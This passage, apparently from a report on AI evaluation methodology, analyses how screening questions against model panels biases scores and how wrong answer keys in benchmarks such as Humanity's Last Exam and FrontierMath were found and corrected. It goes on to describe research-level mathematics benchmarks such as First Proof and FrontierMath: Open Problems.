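Li also measured the extra loss a model incurred when other members of its model line were on the panel. This loss was 0.09 to 0.25 points on BigCodeBench and 0.25 to 1.26 points on MMLU. It did not shrink along with the model's own penalty, because larger random panels contained more models from the same line.

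### New answers and related models

Developers usually run a model again once a benchmark is finished, so the answers they score are not the ones used in the vote. The proof doesn't cover this case, and the screen could in principle raise a model's score on new answers. Li tested this with BigCodeBench's two prompt formats, one that describes the function to write in detail and one that gives a shorter instruction. When panels of eight voted using their answers to the first format, members lost 4.05 points on those answers and 1.24 on their answers to the second. The penalty on the second format was about a third as large at every panel size from 4 to 64. That third presumably reflects tasks that are hard for a model in either format. The rest could be due to chance in the original answers or to the change of prompt.

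A model's score can also fall when related models vote on which tasks to include. For each of seven model lines, Li built pairs of eight-model panels. In each pair, the concentrated panel had four members from the line, and the other kept one of those four and replaced the rest with models of similar ability from other lines. Models from the line that had never voted scored 0.66 points lower on the tasks chosen by the concentrated panel, relative to comparable models from other lines (95% interval 0.51 to 0.80). The effect was detectable in six of the lines, where it ranged from 0.33 to just under one point. It counts as small because Li had set the threshold for a material effect at one point in advance.

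This helps interpret the FrontierScience results. GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the Olympiad questions, one point more than Google's Gemini 3 Pro. A model used in a strict screen would be unlikely to solve three quarters of the remaining questions, so the internal models used for screening were probably weaker than GPT-5.2, or the screen covered only some of the questions. GPT-5.2 is therefore best treated as related to the screening models, and its true lead may be slightly larger than one point. However, Li tested a less strict rule than OpenAI's and did not study screens in which writers could rewrite a question until the models failed.

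The test setup mattered more than the screen. GPT-5.2's score rose from 67.5% to 77.1% as OpenAI let it reason for longer, and the published comparison used a higher effort setting for GPT-5.2 than for the other reasoning models. A one-point lead between the companies' models therefore means little, whether or not the questions were screened.

### Effects on the order of models

Losing a point or two changes a model's rank only if a competitor is that close. To look for such changes, Li compared the rankings of 75 models on all of MMLU with their rankings on the questions MMLU-Pro kept from it. Five of the models had been on the filter panel, and the other 70 were not derived from any model on it. Of the 2,775 pairs of models, 261 changed order, compared with 16 to 39 for random selections of the same number of questions.

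Most of these changes involved models that were close to guessing. The 31 unrelated models that scored below 40% on all of MMLU scored 24% to 27% on the retained questions, where guessing gives 25%, so their order there is largely luck. Among models that scored at least 30% on the retained questions, 7 of 595 pairs changed order, compared with 1 to 8 in random selections. Li chose the 30% cutoff after the run, which weakens this result a little.

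The exception was the Llama 2 line, which made up four of the eight models on the panel. When Li added 79 models derived from those on the panel, 36 pairs of models changed order by more than sampling error could explain. In all 36, the model that fell behind was a descendant of Llama 2. The panel appears to have caused this, but expert reviewers later removed questions from MMLU-Pro too, and the released data don't show which questions were removed at each stage.

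Li compared the order of 11,628 pairs of models on the 148 tasks in BigCodeBench-Hard with their order on all 1,140 BigCodeBench tasks. The order differed in 935 pairs, but random selections of 148 tasks changed the order in between 615 and 975 pairs, and no single change was statistically established. The small number of tasks is enough to explain the differences in order.

Screening questions against one model is riskier than screening them against many. In a 2021 experiment summarised by Li, Jason Phang and colleagues filtered language-understanding tests against one model at a time. The filtered tests were harder for every model, but the ranking depended on which model was used as the filter. A model ranked lower when the filter was the pretrained model it was built from. A laboratory that screens questions with only its newest system is closer to this arrangement than to a panel of 96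 models.

Li used only two benchmarks and drew panels at random, whereas benchmark builders choose theirs. Within those limits, screening changes scores a great deal but has little effect on the ranking of models that score well above chance and are unrelated to the panel.

### When screening is worth it

The practical case for screening is strong because reviewing questions is expensive. Humanity's Last Exam received roughly 57,000 attempts that did not lead to a forwarded question. Reviewing each of them once, at three to five minutes per question, would have taken 2,850 to 4,750 hours. At GPQA's hourly rate, that would have cost $285,000 to $475,000, and the upper figure is nearly the exam's whole prize pool. Without the screen, the organisers would have had to spend about that much on reviewing questions that no longer distinguished between models, or accept far fewer submissions.

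Builders also screen out questions that many models already answer correctly, because these do little to separate models. When two models both solve a question, it adds the same amount to both scores, so it doesn't change the gap between them. *LIME* (2024) describes a smaller benchmark for models that read images, which excludes every question that at least six of ten open models answered correctly.

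However, the wider gaps between models on a screened set can make the comparison look more precise than it is. Suppose two models both solve 800 of 1,000 questions, and on the other 200 the first model alone solves 50 and the second alone solves 30. The first leads by 2 points on the full set and by 10 points on the 200. The standard error grows by about the same factor, from about 0.9 to 4.4 points, so the lead is a little over two standard errors either way. Removing the 800 questions cuts the cost of running the test by four fifths but adds no evidence. To get more evidence, the builders have to spend the saving on new questions that the models don't both solve.

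MMLU-Pro also added new questions. It reports that GPT-4o led GPT-4-Turbo by 1 point on MMLU and by 9 on MMLU-Pro. If both models could solve every question the filter removed, filtering alone would have widened the gap to only about 1.7 points. The new questions and the extra answer options probably account for most of the remaining increase.

The right strictness for a screen depends on when the set has to be useful. A screen that keeps only questions no panel model solves produces a set that separates current models poorly but leaves the most room for later ones. A threshold of one half keeps more questions on which current models differ, though not always many. In late 2025, *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* reported a new test of BigCodeBench-Hard in which 14 of the 148 tasks were solved by every model and 76 by none, so only the remaining 58 could affect the ranking.

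Larger panels reduce the penalty for voting, and panels drawn from many model families reduce the disadvantage to any one family. *ProactiveBench* (2026), which tests whether models take the initiative, shows that a large, mixed panel is feasible. It used 22 models from ten families to remove examples that models could answer straight away, and it reports accuracy before and after the filtering. Li did not test whether a mixed panel gives a more accurate ranking. Li also discusses choosing the questions with models from half of the developers and scoring only models from the other half. This rules out any penalty for a model's own vote, but it leaves the first half's models without scores.

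Disclosure takes almost no effort. Li recommends that builders name the panel members and each one's model line, state the threshold and how they treated ties, and keep every model's result on every candidate question. With those results, anyone can calculate scores on the whole pool. The counts in *ARCH-B* allow an approximate calculation for its panel. When builders publish scores, they should list panel members and their relatives separately from other models and say whether the scored answers are the same ones used for screening. If they are, the panel members' scores are biased downward. Scoring new runs is better, though Li's experiment with two prompt formats suggests that part of the penalty would remain.

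Screening for questions that models fail also collects faulty questions, because a correct answer is marked wrong when the answer key is wrong. Questions that the whole panel fails therefore need closer review than the rest. ARCH-B treated them as possibly ambiguous or invalid and reviewed them by hand. LIME used GPT-4V to check them first, and people then examined the ones it passed.

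## Checking that the answer keys are right

Screening out questions that models answer correctly can remove easy questions, but not those with wrong keys. A correct answer to such a question is marked as a failure, so the question stays in the set, and the share of wrong keys rises.

Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 (5%) have wrong keys, and the models answer 70% of the sound questions correctly. The screen removes 665 of the 950 sound questions and keeps 285. It also keeps all 50 faulty ones, which now make up 50 of 335 questions, or 15%. In general, if w is the share of submissions with wrong keys and p is the share of sound questions that the screen removes, then

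share of wrong keys after the screen = w / [w + (1 − w)(1 − p)]

Stronger models increase the share of wrong answer keys among the questions that remain after the screen. If w is 5%, that share is just under 10% when the models correctly answer 50% of the sound questions, 34% when they answer 90%, and 51% when they answer 95%. When a single success by any model removes a question, p is the share of sound questions that at least one model on the panel answers correctly, so adding models to the panel also increases the share of wrong keys.

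The calculation assumes that no model ever gives the wrong answer in the key. If models made the same mistake as the question's author on ten of the 50 faulty questions, the screen would remove those ten, and wrong keys would make up 12% of the remaining questions instead of 15%. Reviewers can lower the share further, but to get it back to 5% in the first example, they would have to find 35 of the 50 wrong keys without rejecting any sound questions.

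Contributors are unlikely to catch mistakes in their own answer keys. They are competing to write questions that models get wrong, so when every model disagrees with a wrong key, the question looks like a success.

### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

In 2025, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, noticed errors in Humanity's Last Exam while testing its own software on it. Working with biology and chemistry experts, it then compared the answers and explanations for the exam's 321 text-only questions in those subjects with published research. FutureHouse concluded that peer-reviewed evidence directly contradicted about 29% of the answers, plus or minus 3.7 percentage points.

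One of these questions asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002 as a percentage of all terrestrial matter, and the key was oganesson. FutureHouse objected that only five atoms of oganesson have ever been made, that chemists predict it would be a solid, and that papers on the Earth's noble gases leave it out. Another question asked what adult snakeflies have been seen eating, and the key was nectar. The question's author mentioned several papers that recorded this, but FutureHouse found only reports of nectar-feeding in related insects. This makes the key doubtful but doesn't prove it wrong, since the observation may be in a poorly indexed paper.

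The exam's organisers then ran their own review of questions in biology, chemistry and health. Phan and colleagues put the rate of expert disagreement at about 18% and argued that this is normal for difficult expert-level material, noting that physicians often disagree about complex health questions. They added that the figure would rise to 25% if a single dissenting expert were enough to flag a question, a rule they considered close to the one FutureHouse had used.

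It matters a great deal whether one objection is enough to count against a question or a majority is required. If three reviewers independently and mistakenly object to 5% of sound questions each, at least one of them will object to 14% of the sound questions, while a majority will object to fewer than 1%. But a majority rule lets more errors through. If each reviewer has an even chance of noticing a wrong key, at least one of the three will notice it 88% of the time and a majority only 50% of the time. The majority rule is a particular problem for narrow questions, where the one reviewer who knows the subject may be the one who objects.

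The reply therefore accounts for much of the difference between the two audits, but it leaves nearly one question in five in dispute. This could happen even if contributors were not careless. If models could answer 70% of the sound submissions and later reviewers caught no errors, a 6% error rate among submissions would rise to 18% after the screen. The rate is similar in physics, where the separate audit mentioned earlier rejected 16 of 99 reference answers.

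### HLE-Verified

Both of those audits were limited to a few sciences. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covered all 2,500 public questions. Most of the team works at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. Outside experts first judged each question, its answer and the question writer's explanation (the rationale) separately. The team also had each of several models attempt the question eight times and compared their answers with the key. Internal reviewers then accepted 668 questions without changes.

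The team tried to fix the rest without changing what each question was meant to test. Two groups of experts independently proposed corrections, models generated others, and internal experts chose the final version. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The team put the remaining 689 in an "uncertain" group, each with a note on why it was in doubt and what expertise would be needed to settle it.

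The team revised 1,143 of the exam's 2,500 questions (46%), but not all of the revised questions had wrong keys. Many of the revisions changed only the rationale, which isn't used in marking, and others fixed notation. Where the answer itself was at fault, it was usually incorrect rather than incomplete, vague or badly formatted. Incorrect answers made up 71% of the answer faults in chemistry and 97% in biology and medicine.

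Zhai and colleagues tested models on the text-only questions before and after the revision, averaging five attempts per question. They also reported scores on the questions whose wording or answer they had changed.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, after revision | Revised questions, original | Revised questions, after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
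| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Every model gained between 8 and 12 points on the whole set, and no model overtook another. GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the revised questions and 10 on the whole set, so the revised questions must make up about 26% of the total. The same calculation gives 26% for four other models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two. This share is a rough estimate of how many questions had a fault that could affect marking, and it is close to the estimates from the smaller audits. However, it includes some wording changes that may not have affected any answer.

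The revised questions were also easier than the others. If they make up 26% of the total, Grok 4.1 scored about 43% on them and 24% on the unchanged questions, while GPT-5.2 scored about 52% and 40%. Screening questions against a panel of models would produce this pattern, because a question with a wrong key could pass the screen even if the models solved it.

A less comfortable explanation is that, because models helped to find the faults and suggest repairs, some of the new keys may be answers that models tend to give, whether or not they are right. Human experts made the final decisions, which limits this risk but doesn't remove it. There is no sign that the revision favoured Alibaba's own model, Qwen3-Max, which gained slightly less than the average.

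Some of the corrections are debatable. One question concerned speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a faster draft model propose words that the main model accepts or rejects. The task was to give the share of proposals that would be accepted if the same model played both roles. The original answer was less than 1, because the two roles use slightly different calculations on a graphics processor and rounding errors occur. The revised answer is exactly 1, which follows from the algorithm's formula. An engineer who runs this check on real hardware could reasonably defend the original answer.

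Wrong keys can also make a model look overconfident, because answers that it is sure of and gets right are marked wrong. Humanity's Last Exam measures calibration error, the mismatch between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, on a scale of 0 to 100. On the revised questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 after the corrections.

### The correction of FrontierMath

When Besiroglu and colleagues announced FrontierMath in November 2024, they reported that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20, a rate they considered comparable to that of other major benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) gives the original estimate as 7%, including fatal ambiguities and faults in the marking program. By October 2025, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems.

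In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people were reviewing the flagged problems. In version 2, released on 12 June, Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in Tiers 1 to 3, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4. In total, it corrected or removed 147 of 350 problems, or 42%. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical".

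Chance can't explain the difference between 5% and 42%. If 42% of the problems were faulty, a random sample of just 20 would contain at most one faulty problem about 3 times in 10,000. Problems added later are not a good explanation either. One version from November 2024 had 180 problems. If only 5% of those were faulty, about 81% of the 170 added later would have to be faulty to bring the total number of faulty problems to 147.

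The second reviewers probably missed most of the errors. If the true error rate was already 42%, they found about one faulty problem in eight. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and the hardest take days. A reviewer with less time has to follow the author's solution, and in a long argument may easily accept a plausible mistake that they would not have made on their own.

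In 2024, models couldn't help check the answer keys because the best of them solved less than 2% of the problems. A model's failure to match a key gave little indication of whether the key was wrong or the problem was too hard. By 2026, models could solve a large part of the set, so a disagreement was a useful sign that the key could be wrong. Models could also check hundreds of long solutions line by line, which few mathematicians would agree to do.

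The model screen explains little of the error rate here. Only Tier 4 paid authors for problems that a model failed, and 38% of its problems were faulty, compared with 43% in Tiers 1 to 3. Long calculations at the edge of the author's knowledge seem to be error-prone even without a screen.

### What wrong keys do to a score

If a share e of the keys is wrong, a model's expected score is

score = (1 − e) × s + e × m

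where s is the share of soundly keyed questions it solves and m is how often it gives the same wrong answer as the key. With m at zero, a perfect model scores 1 − e. For Tiers 1 to 3 of the original FrontierMath that ceiling would be 57%, or somewhat higher if some of the errors did not change the answer.

Epoch AI had seen something like this ceiling before anyone knew it existed. In October 2025, it made 32 runs of GPT-5 on the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3. The model solved 29% of them on a single run and 46% at least once across all 32. Additional runs helped less and less. The second added 5.4 percentage points, while the last 16 together added only 1.5. A hundred more attempts on each of ten unsolved problems produced no correct answers. Counting every run Epoch AI had on file, from any model, 165 problems (57%) had been solved at least once.

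Epoch AI guessed that unlimited repetition would not raise the share of problems solved past 70%. After allowing 10% for errors, it concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably out of reach for the models of the time. The later audit undermines that conclusion because it found 43% of the problems faulty, the same share as the 125 that went unsolved. The faulty and unsolved problems may not all be the same ones, since a model can match a wrong key or fail a sound question. Still, wrong keys probably explain much of the plateau, because repeated attempts don't help when a correct answer counts as a failure.

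By early 2026 the best scores on the old version were close to the highest that its faulty problems allowed. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives results for GPT-5.4 Pro that work out to about 50% in Tiers 1 to 3. If the faulty problems were all impossible to get right, the model had solved seven eighths of the others. A reader who believed the 5% error rate would have thought that about half the benchmark was still unsolved.

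Two models' scores show how the correction affected results on Tier 4. GPT-5.2 scored 17% on the original version, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*, and 32% on version 2, according to Epoch AI's results page *GPT-5.2*. GPT-5.5 scored 35.4% at its launch, according to gentic.news' *OpenAI GPT-5.5*, and about 75% on version 2, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

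The corrections can't account for all of GPT-5.5's gain. Its score of 35.4% means it solved 17 of the 48 private problems. If it solved those 17 again and all 12 corrected problems, it would have 29 of the 41 private problems in version 2, or 71%. The rest of the gain must have come from different settings or ordinary variation between runs. GPT-5.2's gain, from 8 of 48 to 13 of 41, is small enough for the corrections alone to explain.

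Combining scores from the two versions into one trend exaggerates progress. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scored 88% on version 2 of Tier 4. That is 71 points above GPT-5.2's 17% on the original version, but only 56 points above GPT-5.2's score on version 2.

Epoch AI reports that the order of models on version 2 is similar to the old order, as it was for Humanity's Last Exam. Wrong keys mostly lower all models' scores together and shrink the gaps between them. The order can change when models differ in m, the rate at which their answers match wrong keys. If 20% of the keys are wrong, a model that solves 60% of the sound questions and never matches a wrong key scores 48%. A model that solves only 55% of the sound questions but matches a quarter of the wrong keys scores 49% and ranks higher.

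FutureHouse disputed the answer to a question in Humanity's Last Exam about how long a single-dose ampule stays usable after someone punctures it in a sterile environment. The keyed answer was one hour. FutureHouse and an independent expert read the relevant US pharmacy standard as applying the one-hour limit to vials and requiring ampules to be used immediately. They traced the confusion to a slide from a pharmacy board meeting, which AI research tools also tend to find. A tool could therefore be marked wrong for reading the standard carefully instead of trusting the slide.

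A model can also match wrong keys because it saw them during training. Builders can test for this once they have found the wrong keys in a public set. Correct reasoning should rarely lead to those answers, so a model that gives many of them has probably either memorised the set or learned from the same mistaken sources as the set's writers.

### A procedure for checking keys

The FrontierMath case suggests that checkers should solve each question without seeing the key, as GPQA's expert validators did. At GPQA's rate of about $100 an hour, one eight-hour attempt at each of 350 problems would cost about $280,000. A cheaper approach is to run several models from different developers many times on every question and have people review the questions where the models agree with one another but not with the key. If the models all give different answers, the question may be hard or unclearly worded.

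Checking only the questions where models disagree with the key would introduce a new bias, because nearly every correction would raise the models' scores. Nobody would look at the questions where a model and the key share the same error, so builders should check a random sample of the questions that models get right as well. To publish an error rate, they also need to check a random sample of the whole set. Ten faulty questions in a sample of 100 would put the overall rate between about 5% and 18%, assuming that the checkers miss nothing.

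Reviewers will miss some errors, and a second, independent check of the same questions can help estimate how many. Suppose one checker finds 20 faulty questions and another finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second checker found half of the first one's errors, so a reasonable guess is that the second checker finds half of all errors. That would put the total at about 30, of which the two have found 25. If subtle errors tend to escape both checkers, the real number is higher. Even so, this comparison would have given FrontierMath's makers some warning that a 5% error rate might reflect how many errors the reviewers caught more than how many the problems contained.

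Factual questions also need a literature check, because two experts working from memory can share a misconception. The author should supply a source for the answer, and the checker should read that source and look for others that contradict it. In the ampule case, the checker would have needed to read the pharmacy standard itself, because a summary of it caused the error.

People should decide the disputed cases, preferably without knowing which answer is the key. A model can write a persuasive argument for a wrong answer, and a reviewer may defer to the original author. Giving the reviewer two anonymous solutions reduces both risks. Some cases will remain unsettled, and Zhai and colleagues' uncertain group is a sensible place for them. However, leaving that group out of the score would change the mix of subjects, because the team attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry,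 biomedicine and computer science, and doubtful questions in engineering and the humanities went into the group by default. Reporting scores with and without the group would show how much leaving it out changes the results.

A computer can check every step of a proof written in the language Lean, so problems that ask for such a proof need no answer key, but someone still has to check the problem statements. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* describes a set of 68 mathematical conjectures in Lean. An AI translated 18 of them, and the announcement warns that these translations may still contain errors.

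How to update old scores depends on what was wrong. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records two corrections from January 2026. The marking program for one problem was wrong, so Epoch AI re-marked the stored answers, and five configurations of OpenAI's models gained credit for that problem. The other problem's statement was wrong, so the stored answers were to a different question. Epoch AI had to run the models again, but did so only for those that had scored above 10% on Tier 4. Each model it skipped could have missed credit for at most one problem in 48, or about two percentage points.

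Epoch AI released the corrected FrontierMath set as version 2, listed the changes by date, and kept the old version's results on a separate page, so readers can work out which answer keys a score in an old announcement depended on.

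## Assembling research-level and unsolved problems

Answer keys get harder to write as problems approach research level, and nobody has one for an unsolved problem. In addition, most results in mathematics are proofs, which a program can't compare with a key. The First Proof project collects results that mathematicians have proved but not yet published, and asks experts to referee the models' proofs. FrontierMath: Open Problems and HorizonMath contain unsolved problems whose solution is an object that a program can check, such as a graph or a formula. FrontierMath Erdős consists of unsolved conjectures that a model must settle with a proof in Lean.

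### Solved but unpublished problems

In February 2026, First Proof, a group of academic mathematicians, posted ten problems from their own research and gave the public a week to try AI systems on them. The group did not grade the answers or verify how much people had helped the systems. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava et al., 2026) describes the more formal test that followed in June, with ten new problems.

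The organisers asked mathematicians for problems that had come up in their research and needed a nonstandard insight. Each contributor had to supply a complete proof of at most eight pages that had never appeared online or in any public forum. Contributors agreed not to discuss the problem with an AI system, except through a service that keeps no data, and not to work for AI companies from March to September. Before the tests, they wrote a statement about how new the argument was and how hard the problem had been. One outside expert then refereed each proof.

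The page limit keeps refereeing manageable, but it favours results with short arguments. A model that does well on such problems may still be unable to sustain a 50-page argument.

Gilbert says in *First Proof, Second Proof* that there were around 20 candidate questions. In late April, the contributors tried their candidates on several models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a limit of 30 minutes. The organisers dropped two problems at this stage, one because a model immediately reduced it to a published result and the other because a model's search found a reference that made it easy. The models solved none of the ten problems the organisers eventually chose.

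This model screen probably lowered scores only slightly. The contributors could not try GPT-5.5 Pro because no service offered it without keeping data. It later solved half of the chosen problems. If it had solved both dropped problems and half of the other 18 candidates, it would have scored 55% on the pool instead of 50%.

The organisers chose the ten problems to balance fields of mathematics, geographic locations, and the authors' views of difficulty and novelty. Each problem comes from a different field, ranging from computability theory to von Neumann algebras. The set is therefore broad for its size, but with only one problem per field, a failure is weak evidence about a model's ability in that field.

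### Refereeing the models' proofs

The organisers tested GPT-5.5 Pro and three harnesses built by academic teams: ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus University), Momus (Princeton) and a harness from UCLA. Each system received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to answer them without human help. Only publicly available models could take part. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the organisers turned down offers to test companies' most advanced internal models. The results therefore show what publicly available models could do in May 2026, and the companies' internal models may have been more capable.

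Thirty specialists refereed the 39 submissions under randomly assigned animal names, with two or three referees for each. They could call a proof essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. A comprehensible and correct proof could not be graded below minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations. A gap in a proof counted as a minor revision if the referee judged that another specialist could fix it so reliably that nobody would need to check the repair.

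The editors counted the top two grades as a pass. ProofCouncil passed on six problems, GPT-5.5 Pro and the UCLA harness on five each, and Momus, whose run had technical faults, on one. Seven of the ten problems had a passing answer from at least one system, a combined figure that resembles a pass@4 with four different systems. The best grade on two other problems was major revisions, so counting that grade as a pass would have raised the combined result to nine.

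ProofCouncil passed six problems but submitted answers to only nine of the ten, because errors in OpenAI's service stopped it from answering Problem 6. Abouzaid and colleagues thought ProofCouncil would plausibly have passed that problem, since its main base model, GPT-5.5 Pro, did. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* therefore gave the best system's score as "six or seven" out of ten. With only ten problems, one server failure can change a score by ten percentage points.

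The UCLA harness also used GPT-5.5 Pro as its base model. It cost $4,799, compared with $117 for the model alone, and passed the same five problems. ProofCouncil cost $3,186 and passed two problems that GPT-5.5 Pro failed.

First Proof's contributors knew how much work their problems had taken, which is an advantage over unsolved problems. Six of the ten statements give a usable time estimate.

| Problem | Time, according to its authors | Systems that passed |
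|---|---|---|
| 7, combinatorial topology | A few hours | 4 of 4 |
| 1, computability theory | Several days | 3 of 4 |
| 4, metric geometry | About two weeks, at a third of working time | 0 of 4 |
| 10, von Neumann algebras | Two or three weeks for a strong graduate student | 0 of 4 |
| 5, stochastic equations | Four to five weeks | 1 of 4 |
| 6, lattice theory | Four to five months | 2 of 3 |

The problem that people solved fastest was also the easiest for the systems, but human solving time was otherwise a poor guide to difficulty for the systems. Two systems solved the problem that had taken two mathematicians months, while none made substantial progress on one that had taken part of a two-week period. Six problems are too few for a firm conclusion, but they suggest that even when a set's difficulty for humans is known, its difficulty for models can be unpredictable, as NIST found with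 the questions in GPQA.

A proof can be unpublished even though its main idea is already in the literature. For Problem 2, Richard Schwartz set a variant of his own published theorem about how short a strip of paper can be and still form a Möbius band. He changed the kind of map so that nobody could apply the theorem directly. Before the tests, he wrote that a good graduate student who knew his earlier proof could solve the variant fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years. Three systems passed, all by adapting that proof. ProofCouncil reused the proof's terminology and even its labels without citing it, and the referees noted that a journal would probably have rejected such a paper immediately. The problem tested whether a model could find and adapt a known idea, which is useful in research but much easier than coming up with the idea.

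A problem with a proved result may also lack a complete answer. Problem 3 concerns a weighted average of independent yes-or-no events, each with probability p, and asks for which values of p the average has a probability of at least p of reaching its mean. The authors had proved that this holds for values of p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. They suspected that proving it for all values up to one third might be about as hard as a conjecture that has been only partly solved for almost 40 years. ProofCouncil proved it for a different set of values, including one half, one third and one quarter, and showed that it fails for most values above one third. The referees passed this answer with minor revisions. A program that checked answers against a key could not have accepted both this answer and the authors' own.

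The main drawback of refereeing is that people have to repeat it for every new system. Researchers can use models as referees instead, but then "solved" means something weaker. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a September run of the team's own system, Ansatz, on the same ten problems. The team recorded a pass on all ten, but a model had approved nine of the proofs, and the tenth pass was a partial result on Problem 3. In another experiment, the models that wrote the intermediate results also judged them, and rejected only 3 of 831. A fresh model later re-examined 206 of the approved results and rejected 20. Those 206 were not a random sample, so the 10% is not an estimate of the overall error rate, but it shows that self-approval let through many arguments that another reviewer would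 reject.

### The third batch

In October 2026, First Proof tested five systems on ten more unpublished problems. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) raises the page limit for the human proofs to 12. Referees score correctness, exposition and attribution separately, so readers can tell a wrong proof from a correct one that fails to credit its sources. The organisers also introduced negative scores, so that a system would do better to give no answer than a wrong one.

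In Jiang and colleagues' summary of the results, correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and an answer counted as correct at 0.5 or above. ProofCouncil got nine of the ten right, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, tested on its own, got seven. MerLean, another academic harness, got four, and Siege, which Anthropic built on Claude Opus 5.5, got three. Humanize, which runs on Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone can download, got none.

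Siege declined to answer five of the problems and scored zero on each. It was right on 30% of the set and 60% of the problems it answered. A mathematician who has to check every proof might care more about the second figure, but a system can raise that figure by answering only the easiest problems.

The ProofCouncil and MerLean harnesses both used GPT-6 Astra together with other models. One did better than GPT-6 Astra alone and the other did worse, so adding a harness does not reliably help.

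In its press release, First Proof (2026) says that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each answered two more problems correctly than in the previous batch. That implies ProofCouncil had seven correct answers in June, one more than the editors' published decisions show. The extra answer is presumably for the problem that the server errors interrupted.

Either way, the comparison covers two different sets of problems. A system with a 60% chance of solving each problem in both batches would still score at least two points higher on the second about one time in four. GPT-6 Astra may well be better at research mathematics than GPT-5.5 Pro, but a rise from five to seven is weak evidence of that. The fall in cost is clearer, from $117 to $36 for OpenAI's models and from about $3,200 to $1,888 for ProofCouncil.

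Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system, not counting faults in citation and writing. First Proof plans another batch of new problems for January 2027, which will need another round of refereeing.

### Open problems whose solutions a program can check

Some unsolved problems have solutions that are hard to find but easy to check. Mathematicians searched for decades for three integers whose cubes add up to 42 before finding them in 2019. Each has 17 digits, but a computer can check the sum instantly. Researchers call this difference a generator–verifier gap, and it lets a benchmark include problems that no one has solved yet.

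Epoch AI launched FrontierMath: Open Problems in July 2026 with problems of this kind. By then AI systems had solved some notable research problems, but nobody knew how common such successes were. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* says the set is meant to provide "something of a 'denominator'" for these successes.

Working mathematicians proposed the problems, and an editorial board of three mathematicians, Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik, reviewed them. To qualify for the lowest tier, "Moderately Interesting", a problem must be at least ten years old and at least two independent teams must have worked on it. A "Solid Result" is one a strong researcher would be happy to produce as typical work. A "Major Advance" would get the attention of the typical number theorist or graph theorist, and a "Breakthrough" would get the attention of mathematicians in every field. When more than one tier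 seemed plausible, the board usually chose the lower one.

These tiers rank problems by how much mathematicians would care about a solution, not by how hard it is to find. An important problem can have a short solution that everyone has missed. In Epoch AI's *Editorial Board Commentary*, Bloom warns that mathematicians have often misjudged difficulty in this way and that the same may happen with some of these problems.

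Each problem comes with its own checking program, or verifier. Epoch AI tests the verifiers on related problems with known solutions, but a verifier may still reject a correct answer to the unsolved problem. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that Epoch AI withdrew two problems in July 2026 because their verifiers could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. Epoch AI also accepts some verifiers that provide strong numerical evidence instead of proof. For example, a system that quickly factors certain very large numbers has almost certainly found a new method, although a few examples don't prove that the method always works.

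The verifiers can usually confirm only one of the two possible outcomes. One problem amounts to disproving the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, which concerns whether certain shapes are really spheres. If the conjecture is true, no counterexample exists, and the verifier can't check a proof of the conjecture. If an AI system produced such a proof, Epoch AI would mark the problem as solved by AI once mathematicians had accepted the proof. On the question-and-answer page of *About FrontierMath*, Epoch AI estimates that at least 10% of the problems, and probably less than 40%, have no solution that the verifiers could accept.

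A perfect system could satisfy the verifier on between 30 and 45 of the 50 problems. A system that solved 15 would have solved between a third and a half of the solvable ones. Litt notes that "we'll never know when the benchmark is saturated". Epoch AI does not publish percentage scores for the set. It runs each model four times on every problem and retires a problem once anyone solves it, because later solutions would no longer be discoveries.

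Epoch AI sells access to the verifiers, and at launch OpenAI was the only buyer. Access lets a developer test as many candidate answers as it likes, but it doesn't reveal any solutions, since none are known. A solution found through repeated testing is still new mathematics, but it is weaker evidence of how often the developer's model would succeed in Epoch AI's four runs.

HorizonMath has 101 problems in three classes, which Adamczewski and Bloom describe as conjectured closed forms, optimisation problems, and constructions of objects not known to exist. A closed form is an exact formula for a quantity that mathematicians can otherwise only calculate approximately. For example, π²/6 is a closed form for the infinite sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, which is about 1.6449. HorizonMath accepts a formula if it matches a reference value calculated to high precision.

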